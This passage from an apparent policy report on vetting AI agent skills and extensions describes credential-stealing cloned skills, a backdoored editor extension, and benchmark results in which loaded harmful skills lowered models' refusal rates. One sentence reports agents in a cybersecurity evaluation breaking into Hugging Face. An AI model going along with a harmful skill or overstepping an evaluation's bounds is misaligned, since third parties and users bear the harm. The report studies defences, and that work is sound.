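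Someone then has to confirm the report. A marketplace can't delete everything that people complain about, but more people may install a harmful skill while it waits. On 11 July, the skills.sh list of trending skills showed 46,600 installs across six of the clones. Hiding a skill while someone checks it seems a reasonable compromise, since a harmless skill would lose only a few days of new users. But under an automatic rule like ClawHub's, which needed only four reports, a few people could hide a skill they dislike.

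Delisting can be quick. Vercel and GitHub removed the cloned skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) describes how the operator of Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions, responded to an attack that month. It reports that the operator removed all known malicious extensions "immediately upon notification", though it gives no figure in hours, and that the operator revoked or replaced the associated access tokens so that attackers couldn't keep using them. These measures don't stop an attacker from opening a new account or uploading a near-copy, as happened on ClawHub in February.

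These response times leave out the longest delay, which came before the report. The cloned skills were malicious for more than 500 hours, and at most 12 of those came after the report, so finding the skills sooner would have helped far more than a strict deadline for acting on reports. Detection was faster on PyPI, the main registry for Python code, where the same attacker published two malicious packages in July. Amazon's scanning service and a researcher identified one in under two hours, and the researcher identified the other within an hour. Even so, PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July, so identifying malware quickly doesn't necessarily stop people from downloading it.

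The MCP Registry's moderation policy sets no deadline for removing harmful servers. Its maintainers take servers down by hand, and the Model Context Protocol project lists community reporting only as a feature under consideration. Harmless test skills can stay up longer than malicious ones. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found that the file for AIR's test skill was still public on 23 September, three months after AIR revealed that it was a test.

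### Why deletion at the MCP Registry may not reach users

Most people never look at the official MCP Registry directly. Lebedel (2026) explains in *The MCP Registry* that agent applications read from marketplaces and other catalogues that copy the registry's entries. Model Context Protocol expects these catalogues to fetch data about once an hour and keep it in their own storage (*MCP Registry Aggregators*).

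When the maintainers remove a server, they change its status to "deleted". According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the entry's information normally stays readable, and other catalogues may then drop the server but don't have to.

Suppose the registry's maintainers mark a malicious server as deleted at noon. One marketplace fetches the change at 12:40 and removes its listing. Another updates once a week, so it offers the server for several more days. A third adds new servers but never checks the status of old ones, and could list this one indefinitely. Removing a listing doesn't affect people who have already installed the server, and the registry has no list of who is running it. If the server is remote, it keeps working at the publisher's web address, and applications already connected to it can keep sending it data.

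In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, an engineer from the team behind NuGet, a Microsoft package registry, told the MCP Registry project they were worried that a slow downstream catalogue could delay an urgent removal. The respondent said npm, PyPI and similar registries are responsible for deleting malicious code, because the MCP Registry doesn't host code. The respondent conceded that the project probably also needed a central way to manage removals, but said it had no long-term resources to run one.

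Leaving deletion to npm works fairly well for servers that people install as packages. Once npm removes a package, nobody can install it from npm, whichever catalogue they found it in. But a remote server may have no package for npm to remove. Someone would have to persuade the company that hosts it to shut it down, or each application would have to block its address.

The project has since made deletions easier to follow. *Publisher-managed "deleted" support* (2026), a change to the registry's software from February, hides deleted servers from the ordinary list but includes them when a catalogue requests changes since a given time. It also lets publishers mark their own servers as deleted, for instance after renaming them. "Deleted" can now mean that a server is malware or that its publisher has retired it. An optional message can explain which, but a marketplace that wants to warn users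 about malware can't rely on the status alone.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry for agents that would avoid this ambiguity by using separate states such as "deprecated", "retired" and "revoked", each with a time and a reason. The paper also proposes a limit on how long copies of the registry may take to pass on a change. This could shorten the delay at marketplaces that agree to the limit, but it wouldn't remove anything from a user's computer.

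### Dealing with copies people have already installed

After the skills.sh campaign, users had to remove the malicious skills themselves, as The Next Web reported in *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Removing a skill may not be enough. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its computer as compromised if the malware ran, and replacing any passwords or keys it could have reached unless it's certain the malware didn't run.

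Users can do this only if they know they are affected. A marketplace that lets people install skills without an account may have no way to contact them. The agent application is often better able to reach them, because it could compare installed skills with a list of known malicious ones and show a warning the next time it starts.

Someone uploaded a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension to the marketplace run by Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the copy was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the whole marketplace and checked its access logs for other tampering. It also worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

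Cursor's notice gave the affected version numbers and the hours when the extension was available, so users could tell whether they needed to act. But updating to a clean version didn't remove everything the tampered one had left on the computer.

To give such precise warnings, a marketplace needs to keep records of what it removes. If it erases a listing completely, users can't check whether the version on their computer was the malicious one, and investigators lose evidence. Zenity Labs used copies of old web pages saved by the Internet Archive to show that the cloned skills were trending in July. The MCP Registry helps by keeping deleted entries readable, but it preserves only the description, not the code.

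### What fixed versions, fingerprints, signatures and repeat scans add

A user can pin a tool, or fix it to one version, so that it doesn't update automatically. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends pinning because it stops a compromised update from spreading this way. Someone who had pinned one of the cloned skills before 11 July would have kept the harmless version, but someone who first installed it on 12 July would have pinned the malicious one.

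Pinning also delays security fixes. One compromise is to wait a few days before installing an ordinary update, in case someone else finds a problem first. A one-day wait would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, but not the cloned skills, which nobody reported for three weeks.

A version number is only a label, so a careful application would also check a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character of the file does. Li and colleagues recommend that when a user decides to trust a skill, the application tie that decision to the skill's fingerprint, so that it has to ask again if the files change. The MCP Registry stores fingerprints for one type of package but doesn't check them itself, according to Lebedel. The agent application checks them when it installs the package.

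A matching fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been unsafe from the start. The fingerprint also can't detect changes to a web page the skill relies on or to a program on the publisher's own machines.

Signed releases add proof of where a file came from, because the application checks the publisher's cryptographic signature before installing it. In the Cursor case, the tampered extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account, but an Anthropic employee said that the company had neither built nor published it. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that attackers had used a stolen marketplace credential. If the editor had required a signature from a key that only Anthropic held, the stolen credential would probably not have been enough. Signatures help much less against attackers who publish malware under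 their own names, as the ClawHavoc attackers did, because they can sign it themselves.

Of these measures, only repeat scans can catch a tool that was harmful from the start but passed its first check. The security company PolicyLayer says it checks npm for new versions every 10 minutes and contacts remote MCP servers every hour, and that it rescans a server if its tools change. It could still miss a server that changes its behavior but not its list of tools.

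Rescanning skills only when they change would require fairly few scans. Most of the software-engineering skills from ClawHub in *Inside the Skill Market* were never updated, and some of those with many versions were the same thing released repeatedly. But skills that rely on outside pages can become harmful without a new version, so a marketplace would need to regularly recheck both the skills and the pages. Detectors sometimes give a different verdict on an unchanged skill, so frequent scans would also produce some new false alarms.

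### Bouzoukas's six duties and four questions

Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace should be able to tell from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it was stopped. If it can't, he thinks it isn't ready to distribute add-ons that act with users' access at scale. He also proposes six minimum duties. The table compares them with what a catalogue that holds only descriptions, such as the MCP Registry, could do.

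| Duty | What a catalogue of descriptions could do |
|---|---|
| Verify the publisher's signature and track versions | Confirm who controls the name and record each version of the description |
| State clearly what the add-on can access, and grant only what it needs | Show what the publisher declares, but grant or refuse nothing |
| Restrict risky actions by default | Nothing |
| Give users a readable record of what ran and what changed | Nothing |
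| Disable an add-on, or one of its permissions, so that it really stops | Mark the entry as deleted |
| Remove abusive add-ons within a stated time and notify affected users | Set a deadline, but not identify the users |

The four questions are even harder to answer for such a catalogue, because it is not involved when the agent acts. In the invoice case, the agent application records which skill it loaded and which tools the agent called. The email provider records the agent's access and the messages it sent. The marketplace records which version it listed and when it removed the listing, but it has no record of whether the bookkeeper's copy has stopped working.

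The questions are still good, but they make more sense as a test of everyone involved than of the marketplace alone. A company that runs both a directory and an agent application, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, could answer many more of them than the MCP Registry can. It would be fairer to ask an open catalogue to identify a harmful tool's exact version and publisher, and to notify other catalogues promptly of removals.

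Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish the share of add-ons with verified publishers and clear statements of access, and the typical time taken to disable an add-on and to remove it once someone has judged it malicious. The response time for the cloned skills would look good, at under 12 hours, even though they had been stealing credentials for up to three weeks. Marketplaces should therefore also publish how long each malicious version was available before they removed it.

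### The privacy cost of activity logs

A full log of the invoice agent's work would help the finance team but could also expose it, because the log would include suppliers' names, bank details and the contents of emails. If the marketplace kept such logs for every customer, it would learn a great deal about their businesses and become an attractive target for thieves.

The Cursor incident shows this risk is real. CyberSec24 reports that the attackers first obtained stored records, mostly from 2025, of what Cursor's coding agents had done. Some of these records contained credentials, which the attackers reportedly used to get into more of Cursor's systems. Cursor says fewer than 0.05% of its users had records exposed. It had shared access to the records with an outside company that helped it train and run AI models, so they were not the kind of accountability logs Bouzoukas proposes. However,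 those logs would contain much the same information.

The simplest protection is to keep the log with the user or employer instead of the marketplace, and to record less. To investigate the forwarded attachment, the finance team needs to know which skill was active, which tool sent the message, when, and to whom. A fingerprint of the file would identify the attachment, so the team doesn't need a second copy. The team could then give an investigator the relevant entries without handing over the rest.

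### Who should control a remote off switch?

The most direct way to deal with copies that are already installed is to disable them remotely. Pautsch and colleagues note that phone app stores can already do this to malicious apps on users' devices. An agent application could similarly refuse to load any skill whose fingerprint is on a block list. This would stop exact copies wherever they came from, but an attacker could evade the list by changing one character and republishing the skill.

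The switch could also do a lot of damage. Someone who stole control of it could disable tools that thousands of firms depend on, and the stolen credential in the Cursor case suggests that marketplaces can't rule this out. A mistake could have the same effect. Merely removing a small package called left-pad from the npm registry disrupted thousands of software projects that relied on it. An owner could also use the switch against a competitor or a critic.

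The switch is still worth having, but these dangers are a reason to limit it. It should normally disable one version of a tool, or a single permission, as Bouzoukas's proposal allows. For example, removing the invoice skill's permission to send email would stop the leak while letting the firm continue matching bills. If a tool is stealing passwords, disabling it at once and reviewing the decision afterwards is clearly better than waiting. If it has an ordinary security flaw, a warning and a few days' notice would usually be enough.

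Publishers also need a way to challenge mistakes, which none of Bouzoukas's six duties provides. The MCP Registry accepts appeals through GitHub, even though it has much less power over users' tools than it would with an off switch. Pautsch and colleagues suggest keeping logs of revocation decisions that outsiders can audit. A log for an off switch should record who used the switch, on which version of the tool, and why, so that the publisher can contest the decision and an employer can decide whether to look for a replacement.

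## How can gatekeepers protect people who never chose the agent?

Detectors, approval prompts and limits on access mainly protect the person who installs a tool, and they work best when that person wants protection. Suppose a salesman installs a skill that collects strangers' email addresses and sends them misleading offers. The recipients are third parties who had no say in its use. The skill matches its description, so a detector for hidden behaviour would find nothing. The salesman gives it access to his mailbox, approves every prompt and has no reason to report it.

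Third parties can also suffer when the user means well, as when the invoice skill forwarded the supplier's confidential attachment. The firm wanted to prevent that leak too, so anything that protected the firm would have protected the supplier. Protecting third parties is harder when the user gains from the harm, as with spam, fraud, the collection of personal data and attacks on other people's computers.

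### How many skills are meant for harmful uses?

In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish malicious skills, which attack their own user, from harmful skills, whose advertised purpose breaks AI companies' usage policies. They audited 98,440 skills that were on ClawHub and skills.rest in March 2026.

The 21 categories of harm are based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Fourteen cover prohibited uses, such as fraud and cyber attacks. The other seven cover sensitive work, such as medical advice or hiring. A skill for such work counts as harmful if it provides for neither review by a qualified person nor disclosure that AI is being used.

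The language model GPT-5.4-Mini read each skill's name, description and section headings and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1 in every category. The researchers averaged three runs and counted a skill as harmful if its highest score passed 0.6. By this measure, 4,858 skills (4.93%) were harmful. The share was 8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on skills.rest.

The true share could be lower or higher. When two people checked 500 skills by hand, about 74% of the model's flags were correct. At that rate, about 3,600 of the flagged skills would be harmful, or 3.7% of the total. But the 500 included only skills that had scored at least 0.5, so the check didn't measure how many harmful skills scored lower. The model also never read the full instructions, so it could have missed a harmful skill whose headings looked harmless.

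The definition of a harmful skill is also broad. About a third of the flagged skills fall under sensitive work, and some of these may be carefully written and useful. For example, a medical skill based on published clinical research counts as harmful if it lets an agent assess patients without a clinician's review. If only prohibited uses are counted, the share of harmful skills is 3.2%. The most common categories overall were cyber attacks, privacy violations and fraud.

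Harmful skills were at least as popular as others. On ClawHub, the median harmful skill had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for the rest.

### Checking what a skill is for

Jiang and colleagues say that registries scan for security problems but don't check whether a skill's purpose complies with usage policies. ClawHub's current rules do ban some harmful purposes, such as covert monitoring. The registries removed some skills after the researchers reported their findings.

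A registry could run a similar model on every submission, but it would need people to check the results. Automatically removing all 4,858 skills would have removed about 1,260 harmless ones. At ten minutes per skill, one person could review all 4,858 in about five months. Starting with the most active publishers would help, because on skills.rest a tenth of the publishers of harmful skills had published 48% of those skills, and one account had published 82.

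Some decisions would be difficult no matter how much time the reviewer had, because the registry can examine a tool but not how it will be used. A password-cracking tool, for example, could help a company test its own systems or help a thief break into someone else's. Jiang and colleagues recommend stronger controls for the most sensitive categories, including identity checks on publishers and expert review before listing.

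### How models behaved with harmful skills

If a registry lists a harmful skill, the model may still refuse to follow it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues assembled 200 harmful skills, ten in each of 20 categories. They took 138 from the two registries and wrote the other 62 themselves, because some categories were rare.

They gave six models the same harmful request with and without a related skill. They also tested loading the skill without stating a harmful task, asking the model only to plan how to carry out the skill's intended purpose. The table shows how often each model refused for the 130 skills in the prohibited categories.

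| Model | Harmful request, no skill | Harmful request with skill | Skill with no stated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% | 99% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 72% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 26% | 0% |
| Average | 91% | 65% | 15% |

The first two columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same request. Adding the skill cut the average refusal rate by 26 percentage points, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-Mini, so a model can be trained to keep refusing.

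The last column is harder to interpret because a model that plans a skill's "intended purpose" may partly repeat instructions the user already has. Still, the low refusal rates suggest that models look for harm more in the user's request than in the skill's contents. An agent application could reduce this risk by having a model judge each skill's purpose before loading it.

The models almost never refused sensitive work, with or without a skill. When they had both a skill and a task, only 16% of their answers recommended human review. When the researchers told them to recommend it, at least 94% did. An application could therefore add this safeguard with fairly little effort by including the instruction itself. The models followed instructions to disclose the use of AI less often, in 41% to 74% of answers.

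The experiment measured written plans, not completed actions, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may refuse more often.

### Four proposals for holding agents' users to account

Someone harmed by an agent needs to know who is responsible and whether anyone can repair the damage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes several systems for this that would operate outside the agent. The table applies four of these to three kinds of gatekeeper.

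| Proposal | Registry | Website | Payment network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the agent to a responsible person | Verify who published the tool | Link the agent to a verified account | Link each payment to a verified account holder |
| Certify the agent's properties | Show certificates and remove invalid ones | Require a certificate for risky actions | Require proof of human approval for large payments |
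| Report incidents | Accept reports from people who never used the tool | Report the agent to its operator | Collect reports from merchants and cardholders |
| Undo actions | Very little | Delete posts or cancel orders | Reverse the payment |

**Tying an agent to a person.** Someone verifies a person's or company's identity, then links it to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's licence plate. A registry can do only part of this, because it knows who published a skill but not who is using it. In the spam example, the salesman using the agent is responsible, and the email provider is better placed to link the agent to him because he has an account there.

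Verified identities also make it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite the case of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

Knowing who runs an agent doesn't settle who should pay for the harm it causes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss a rule that would make anyone whose agent makes contracts legally accountable for everything it does. They point out that the law seldom holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee very little of what it does. Another option is to let courts treat the agent as a legal person with its own assets, but a victim could then recover only what the agent owned.

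A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how closely a person supervises it or how it handles confidential information. A website could then let only supervised agents contact its members. This works only if the certifier can verify the claim and the user can't change the agent afterwards.

Chan and colleagues describe how the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Certified agents could likewise turn out to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones if the operators with the most to hide are the most eager to get certificates.

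**Reporting incidents.** Sometimes only the victim notices a problem, as the supplier did. But the supplier couldn't have told a registry which skill was to blame, or even that a skill was involved. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. If the forwarded email had carried one, the email provider could have traced the email to the firm's agent, and the firm could have looked up the skill.

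Chan and colleagues also suggest that agents file reports about other agents. This could produce a lot of useful information, but also many false reports, some from attackers trying to distract investigators. Reports help only if someone acts on them, and when Chan and colleagues were writing, no AI incident-reporting system committed governments or companies to respond.

**Undoing actions.** Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies delete posts. But other harms are permanent. An email provider might be able to withdraw a forwarded attachment before anyone opens it, but not afterwards.

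Reversals can also move the loss to someone else. If an agent orders the wrong goods and the bank reverses the payment after they have shipped, the merchant may bear the loss. Users might supervise their agents less if they expected to get their money back. Chan and colleagues suggest offering reversals only to users who pay for insurance.

### Signed agent traffic on the web

The identification proposal has come furthest in practice. For years, websites recognised automated visitors by the name a program gave or by its internet address. Anyone can copy a name, and many unrelated customers of a cloud company may share its addresses. Web Bot Auth replaces both with a cryptographic signature. It is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the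 1 September version.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy printer paper from an online shop. The method resembles the MCP Registry's check that a publisher controls a domain:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request to the shop with the matching private key and includes the web address.
3. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
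4. If the signature is valid, the shop can allow, slow down or block all requests linked to that address.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the request, although anyone who copied the signed request could resend it until the signature expires. Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address. Meunier and Major describe the protocol as aimed at honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

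The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but a website may keep accepting it until the site next updates its copy of the list.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has built a vetting programme around these signatures. Lee's *The age of agents* announced a "signed agents" category in August 2025. The first four members were ChatGPT agent; Goose, an agent from the payments company Block; and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, two companies that provide browsers for agents.

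Cloudflare's *Verified bots* page now describes one status for both bots and agents. To get it, an operator must identify its traffic reliably, by signature or another approved method, and must not abuse its access. Cloudflare can withdraw the status if, for example, the traffic doesn't match the stated purpose or the operator leaves security flaws unpatched. Each website still decides which bots and agents to admit, and some turn agents away for commercial reasons.

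This vetting covers the company behind an agent better than the person using it. A shop may trust OpenAI without trusting everyone who uses ChatGPT. Cloudflare calls this problem "transitive trust" and is experimenting with passing on information about the user, so a website could block one abusive user without blocking the whole service.

Adoption of request signing is growing from a small base. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), OpenAI signs the ChatGPT agent's requests and Amazon's browser for agents signs by default, while Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. Lumar still called the method niche on the open web in August. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's directory holds hundreds of bots. By comparison, Cloudflare attributed 57.4% of requests for web content in June to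 automated systems. Most of those systems are not agents, so this figure doesn't show how much agent traffic is signed.

Because applications have increased, Cloudflare now uses software to check whether each one duplicates an existing entry and whether the claimed signature or address list is genuine. Staff handle the applications that fail. These checks establish only identity, so Cloudflare has to judge a bot mostly by how it behaves later.

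### Recognising agents in payments

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land. A merchant would learn no more from a signature alone than any other website would. But card networks can more easily tie an agent to a person, because a card payment is already linked to an account holder whose identity a bank has checked. Banks can also refuse or reverse a payment.

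However, the link to an account holder can mislead. If a thief's agent pays with a stolen card, the account leads to the cardholder, who is another victim. Payment controls also do nothing about harm that involves no payment, such as the emails the salesman's agent could send without buying anything.

Signatures on the web have a similar gap. They help websites, which can refuse an agent's requests, more than they help people whose information is on those websites. If an agent collects names and addresses from a public directory, the directory's owner might notice and block it, but the people listed there would probably never find out.

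### Agents that never pass through a registry

A user who can't find a harmful skill in a marketplace can write one in plain English. Jiang and colleagues wrote all ten election-interference skills in their test themselves, and none of them contained scripts. When they loaded these skills without stating a task, the models' plans still scored an average of 0.65 for harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Responses to direct requests without the skills scored below 0.1.

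Someone who runs both the model and the tools on their own computer can also avoid the agent application's checks. Chan and colleagues say that no intermediary can monitor agents run this way, and suggest relying on reports from the people and services the agents deal with. A website can still limit how many messages an account sends, whatever software sends them, and an email provider can filter spam.

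Some agents have nothing to do with a marketplace. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Hugging Face was a third party to that evaluation. Vetting marketplace listings could not have protected it, because the agents were OpenAI's own and didn't come from a marketplace. Signatures wouldn't have stopped them either, since an agent breaking into a system doesn't need to sign its requests. Protection had to come from OpenAI's control of its agents and from Hugging Face's own security.

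Registry checks can still reduce harm from people who would use a ready-made tool but wouldn't build one. They offer much less protection against a determined attacker, and almost none against an AI company that loses control of its own agents.

### Privacy and anonymity

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Someone might send an agent to research an illness, look for a new job or pass documents to a journalist. If every request led back to a named person, websites could build detailed profiles of their users, and a data breach could make those profiles public. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could threaten people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Attackers could also use agents' identifiers to pick out valuable targets.

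An agent can be traceable without its user being publicly named. A trusted organisation could hold the user's identity and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. A credential could also confirm that a real person is responsible without revealing who it is. With both methods, someone still holds sensitive data, and Chan and colleagues leave open who should have access to it and when.

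Web Bot Auth avoids part of the problem by identifying the service instead of the user. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and recommend one that represents a company or role. Cloudflare's experiment with passing on information about users would weaken this protection but make it easier to stop a single user who is causing harm.

Meunier and Major also say that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated or evasive, and that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Websites can still do so. If many of them blocked unsigned agents, agents would in practice have to sign, and whoever decides which signatures to trust would have a lot of power. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's programme already puts Cloudflare in that position. Any website can check signatures itself,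 but a small shop may find it easier to accept Cloudflare's list.

Websites have the most reason to identify an agent's user when the agent can do real damage, for example by opening accounts, spending money or emailing thousands of strangers. Victims may then need to find the person responsible. A website has little reason to ask who sent an agent that only reads public pages at a reasonable speed, since this poses little risk to anyone. Even for the riskier actions, the website usually needs to know only that someone can trace the user, and can leave the name with the organisation that checked it.

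## Do gatekeepers have reason to vet well?

Gatekeepers have some reason to vet tools, but usually less than would be best for everyone affected. A marketplace pays the full cost of its checks, while users and third parties would have suffered most of the harm that the checks prevent.

### What a gatekeeper gains and loses by vetting

A marketplace that becomes known for malware can lose users. ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal within weeks of the ClawHavoc reports, so bad publicity can prompt more vetting. But it does so only after something has gone wrong, and only if people can trace the harm to the marketplace.

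Phone makers were slow to respond to this kind of pressure. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), the early iPhone and Android systems left users' data largely unprotected from app developers. Apple and Google limited apps' permissions only after several years, multiple privacy scandals and action by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Business customers are harder for AI companies to ignore. Before signing a contract, a large company may ask how the provider checks add-ons, and it can choose another provider if it dislikes the answer. The official MCP Registry depends on community support and has no such contracts to lose.

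A marketplace can also earn more if users trust its catalogue. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, point out that shoppers pay less when they fear harmful products, which reduces the platform's earnings too. This gives a marketplace a reason to keep out bad tools, if users can tell a careful marketplace from a careless one. The threat of lawsuits would add another reason where the law allows them.

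However, a marketplace attracts users partly by offering many tools, and any rule strict enough to keep out bad tools will also keep out some good ones. A developer whose harmless tool is rejected can publish it elsewhere and may not come back. A marketplace that charges a listing fee or takes a commission also loses income from every tool it rejects.

A marketplace's fees can also affect its standards. Hua and Spier summarise a 2022 model by Teh in which a minimum quality standard makes it easier for consumers to search, so sellers compete harder. The platform may then admit too many sellers or too few, depending on its fees. For instance, a platform that takes a percentage of sales may not want competition to push prices down.

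These pressures are weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. The salesman is satisfied with the marketplace that supplied his skill, and the people who receive his misleading emails don't use that marketplace, so they can't punish it by leaving.

### A small model of vetting effort

A gatekeeper that cares only about its own costs will add checks until the last one costs as much as it saves the gatekeeper in harm. If *C*(*e*) is the cost of vetting effort *e*, *H*(*e*) the harm that remains and *s* the gatekeeper's share of that harm, the gatekeeper minimises *C*(*e*) + *sH*(*e*). The level of effort that is best for everyone together minimises *C*(*e*) + *H*(*e*), which counts all the harm.

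Suppose the tools in a marketplace would do $1 million of harm a year without vetting. Each reviewer costs $60,000 a year and halves the harm that remains. The marketplace bears 20% of the harm, through lost customers and refunds. These numbers are invented to illustrate the model.

| Reviewers | Harm that remains | Harm the last reviewer prevents | Marketplace's share of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
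| 0 | $1,000,000 | – | – |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $62,500 | $62,500 | $12,500 |
| 5 | $31,250 | $31,250 | $6,250 |

The marketplace hires one reviewer, because a second would cost $60,000 and save it only $50,000. If all the harm is counted, four reviewers would be best, lowering the total cost of harm and vetting from $560,000 to $302,500. A fifth would cost more than the harm it prevented, so some harm remains even with four.

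The marketplace would hire nobody if it bore less than 12% of the harm, and would hire all four only if it bore at least 96%. Nobody has measured these shares for real gatekeepers, but an AI company whose own agent runs the tool probably bears a larger share than an open catalogue does, because customers know whom to blame.

Cheaper checks would help even if the marketplace's share stayed at 20%. If better software cut the cost of one reviewer's work to $15,000 without making it less effective, the marketplace would pay for three reviewers' work, and the remaining harm would fall from $500,000 to $125,000.

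### Scanning is cheap, but reviewing flags is expensive

Yang and colleagues estimated what each detector costs to run, using prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many AI models. Skill-vetter, the most accurate detector in their test, costs $0.00116 per skill with Qwen3.6 and $0.50575 with GPT-5.4. Scanning all 85,130 skills they crawled on ClawHub once would cost about $99 with Qwen3.6 and about $43,000 with GPT-5.4.

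The extra money spent on running skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 would be largely wasted, because it wrongly flags far more harmless skills with that model. Across the twelve combinations of detector and model tested, those that used more computing generally did no better.

Most of the expense comes after the scan, when people review the flags. The table below assumes that 1% of the skills are malicious and that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag and costs $50 an hour. These assumptions are illustrative, but the scanning prices and error rates come from the test.

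| | Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of scanning | $99 | $43,000 |
| Skills flagged | 6,100 | 26,800 |
| Hours of review | 1,020 | 4,460 |
| Cost of review | $51,000 | $223,000 |

With the cheaper model, reviewing the flags costs about 500 times as much as producing them. To save money, a marketplace could block every flagged skill and review only those whose developers appeal, but this would block about 5,300 harmless skills. If half of those skills' developers appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would take about 1,330 hours, more than reviewing every flag at the start.

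SkillsMP has no scanner, and the cost of scanning does not justify that. One pass over its four million skill files would cost about $4,600 with the cheaper setup, plus the work of installing and maintaining the detector. Reviewing the flags would cost about $2.4 million on the same assumptions. SkillsMP could publish the results unreviewed at very little cost, but most of the warnings would be false alarms.

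### Anthropic's malware scan is for Enterprise customers only

Anthropic offers an automatic malware scan to business customers on its Enterprise plan but not to those on its cheaper Team plan. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) objects that Team customers can use the same add-ons without the scan. It reports that the Team plan is for 2 to 150 people and the Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a ten-person firm would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has people to get the scan.

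Anthropic offers a scan of skills and plugins on Enterprise plans at no extra cost, according to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. The scan runs when someone uploads or edits a skill or plugin from outside the organisation, and usually takes one or two minutes. Claude reads the contents and gives a "pass", which lets the add-on install normally, a "warn", which puts it behind a caution banner, or a "fail", which blocks it unless someone with the right permission overrules the scan.

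Even for Enterprise customers, the scan doesn't cover MCP servers, add-ons already in the organisation, or skills users create with Claude. It also doesn't run for organisations with certain privacy arrangements, such as those set up to handle US medical records. Anthropic warns that a pass "isn't a guarantee" of safety.

Neither that page nor Anthropic's guide *Skills for enterprise* gives a reason for leaving out the other plans. Computing costs are unlikely to be the main reason. Vetting 100 uploaded skills a month for a small firm would cost about $50 even at skill-vetter's highest price, and about 12 cents at its lowest. Anthropic's own scan may cost more or less than this, but the company already gives it to Enterprise customers free.

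A more plausible practical reason is that somebody has to fix the problem when the scan blocks a harmless skill, and a large company is more likely to have an administrator who can. Anthropic may also want to make its most expensive plan more attractive. Novaknown compares the restriction to the "SSO tax", the practice of reserving secure staff logins for customers on the most expensive plans.

Anthropic checks the add-ons in its own directories, and its Enterprise scan is for files that customers bring in from elsewhere. Novaknown's claim that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only if a company has the Enterprise plan is therefore misleading. Novaknown also contrasts Anthropic with Microsoft, which it says scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for all users, but that marketplace is more like Anthropic's directories than like the files customers bring in.

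The main complaint is still fair, because the firms without a scan are the least likely to employ anyone who can read a skill's code. *Skills for enterprise* offers a manual checklist, which includes listing every command a skill uses and checking where its web links lead, but a bookkeeper could follow little of it. A malicious invoice skill could then leak a supplier's contract, and Anthropic's revenue depends much less on the supplier or the bookkeeper's firm than on a large customer. Extending the scan to every paid plan would be a cheap way to protect small firms and their suppliers, even if Anthropic offered less help with disputed results.

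### When publishers pay for their own certificates

A marketplace could cover the cost of human review by charging publishers for it, but this would make the publisher the reviewer's customer.

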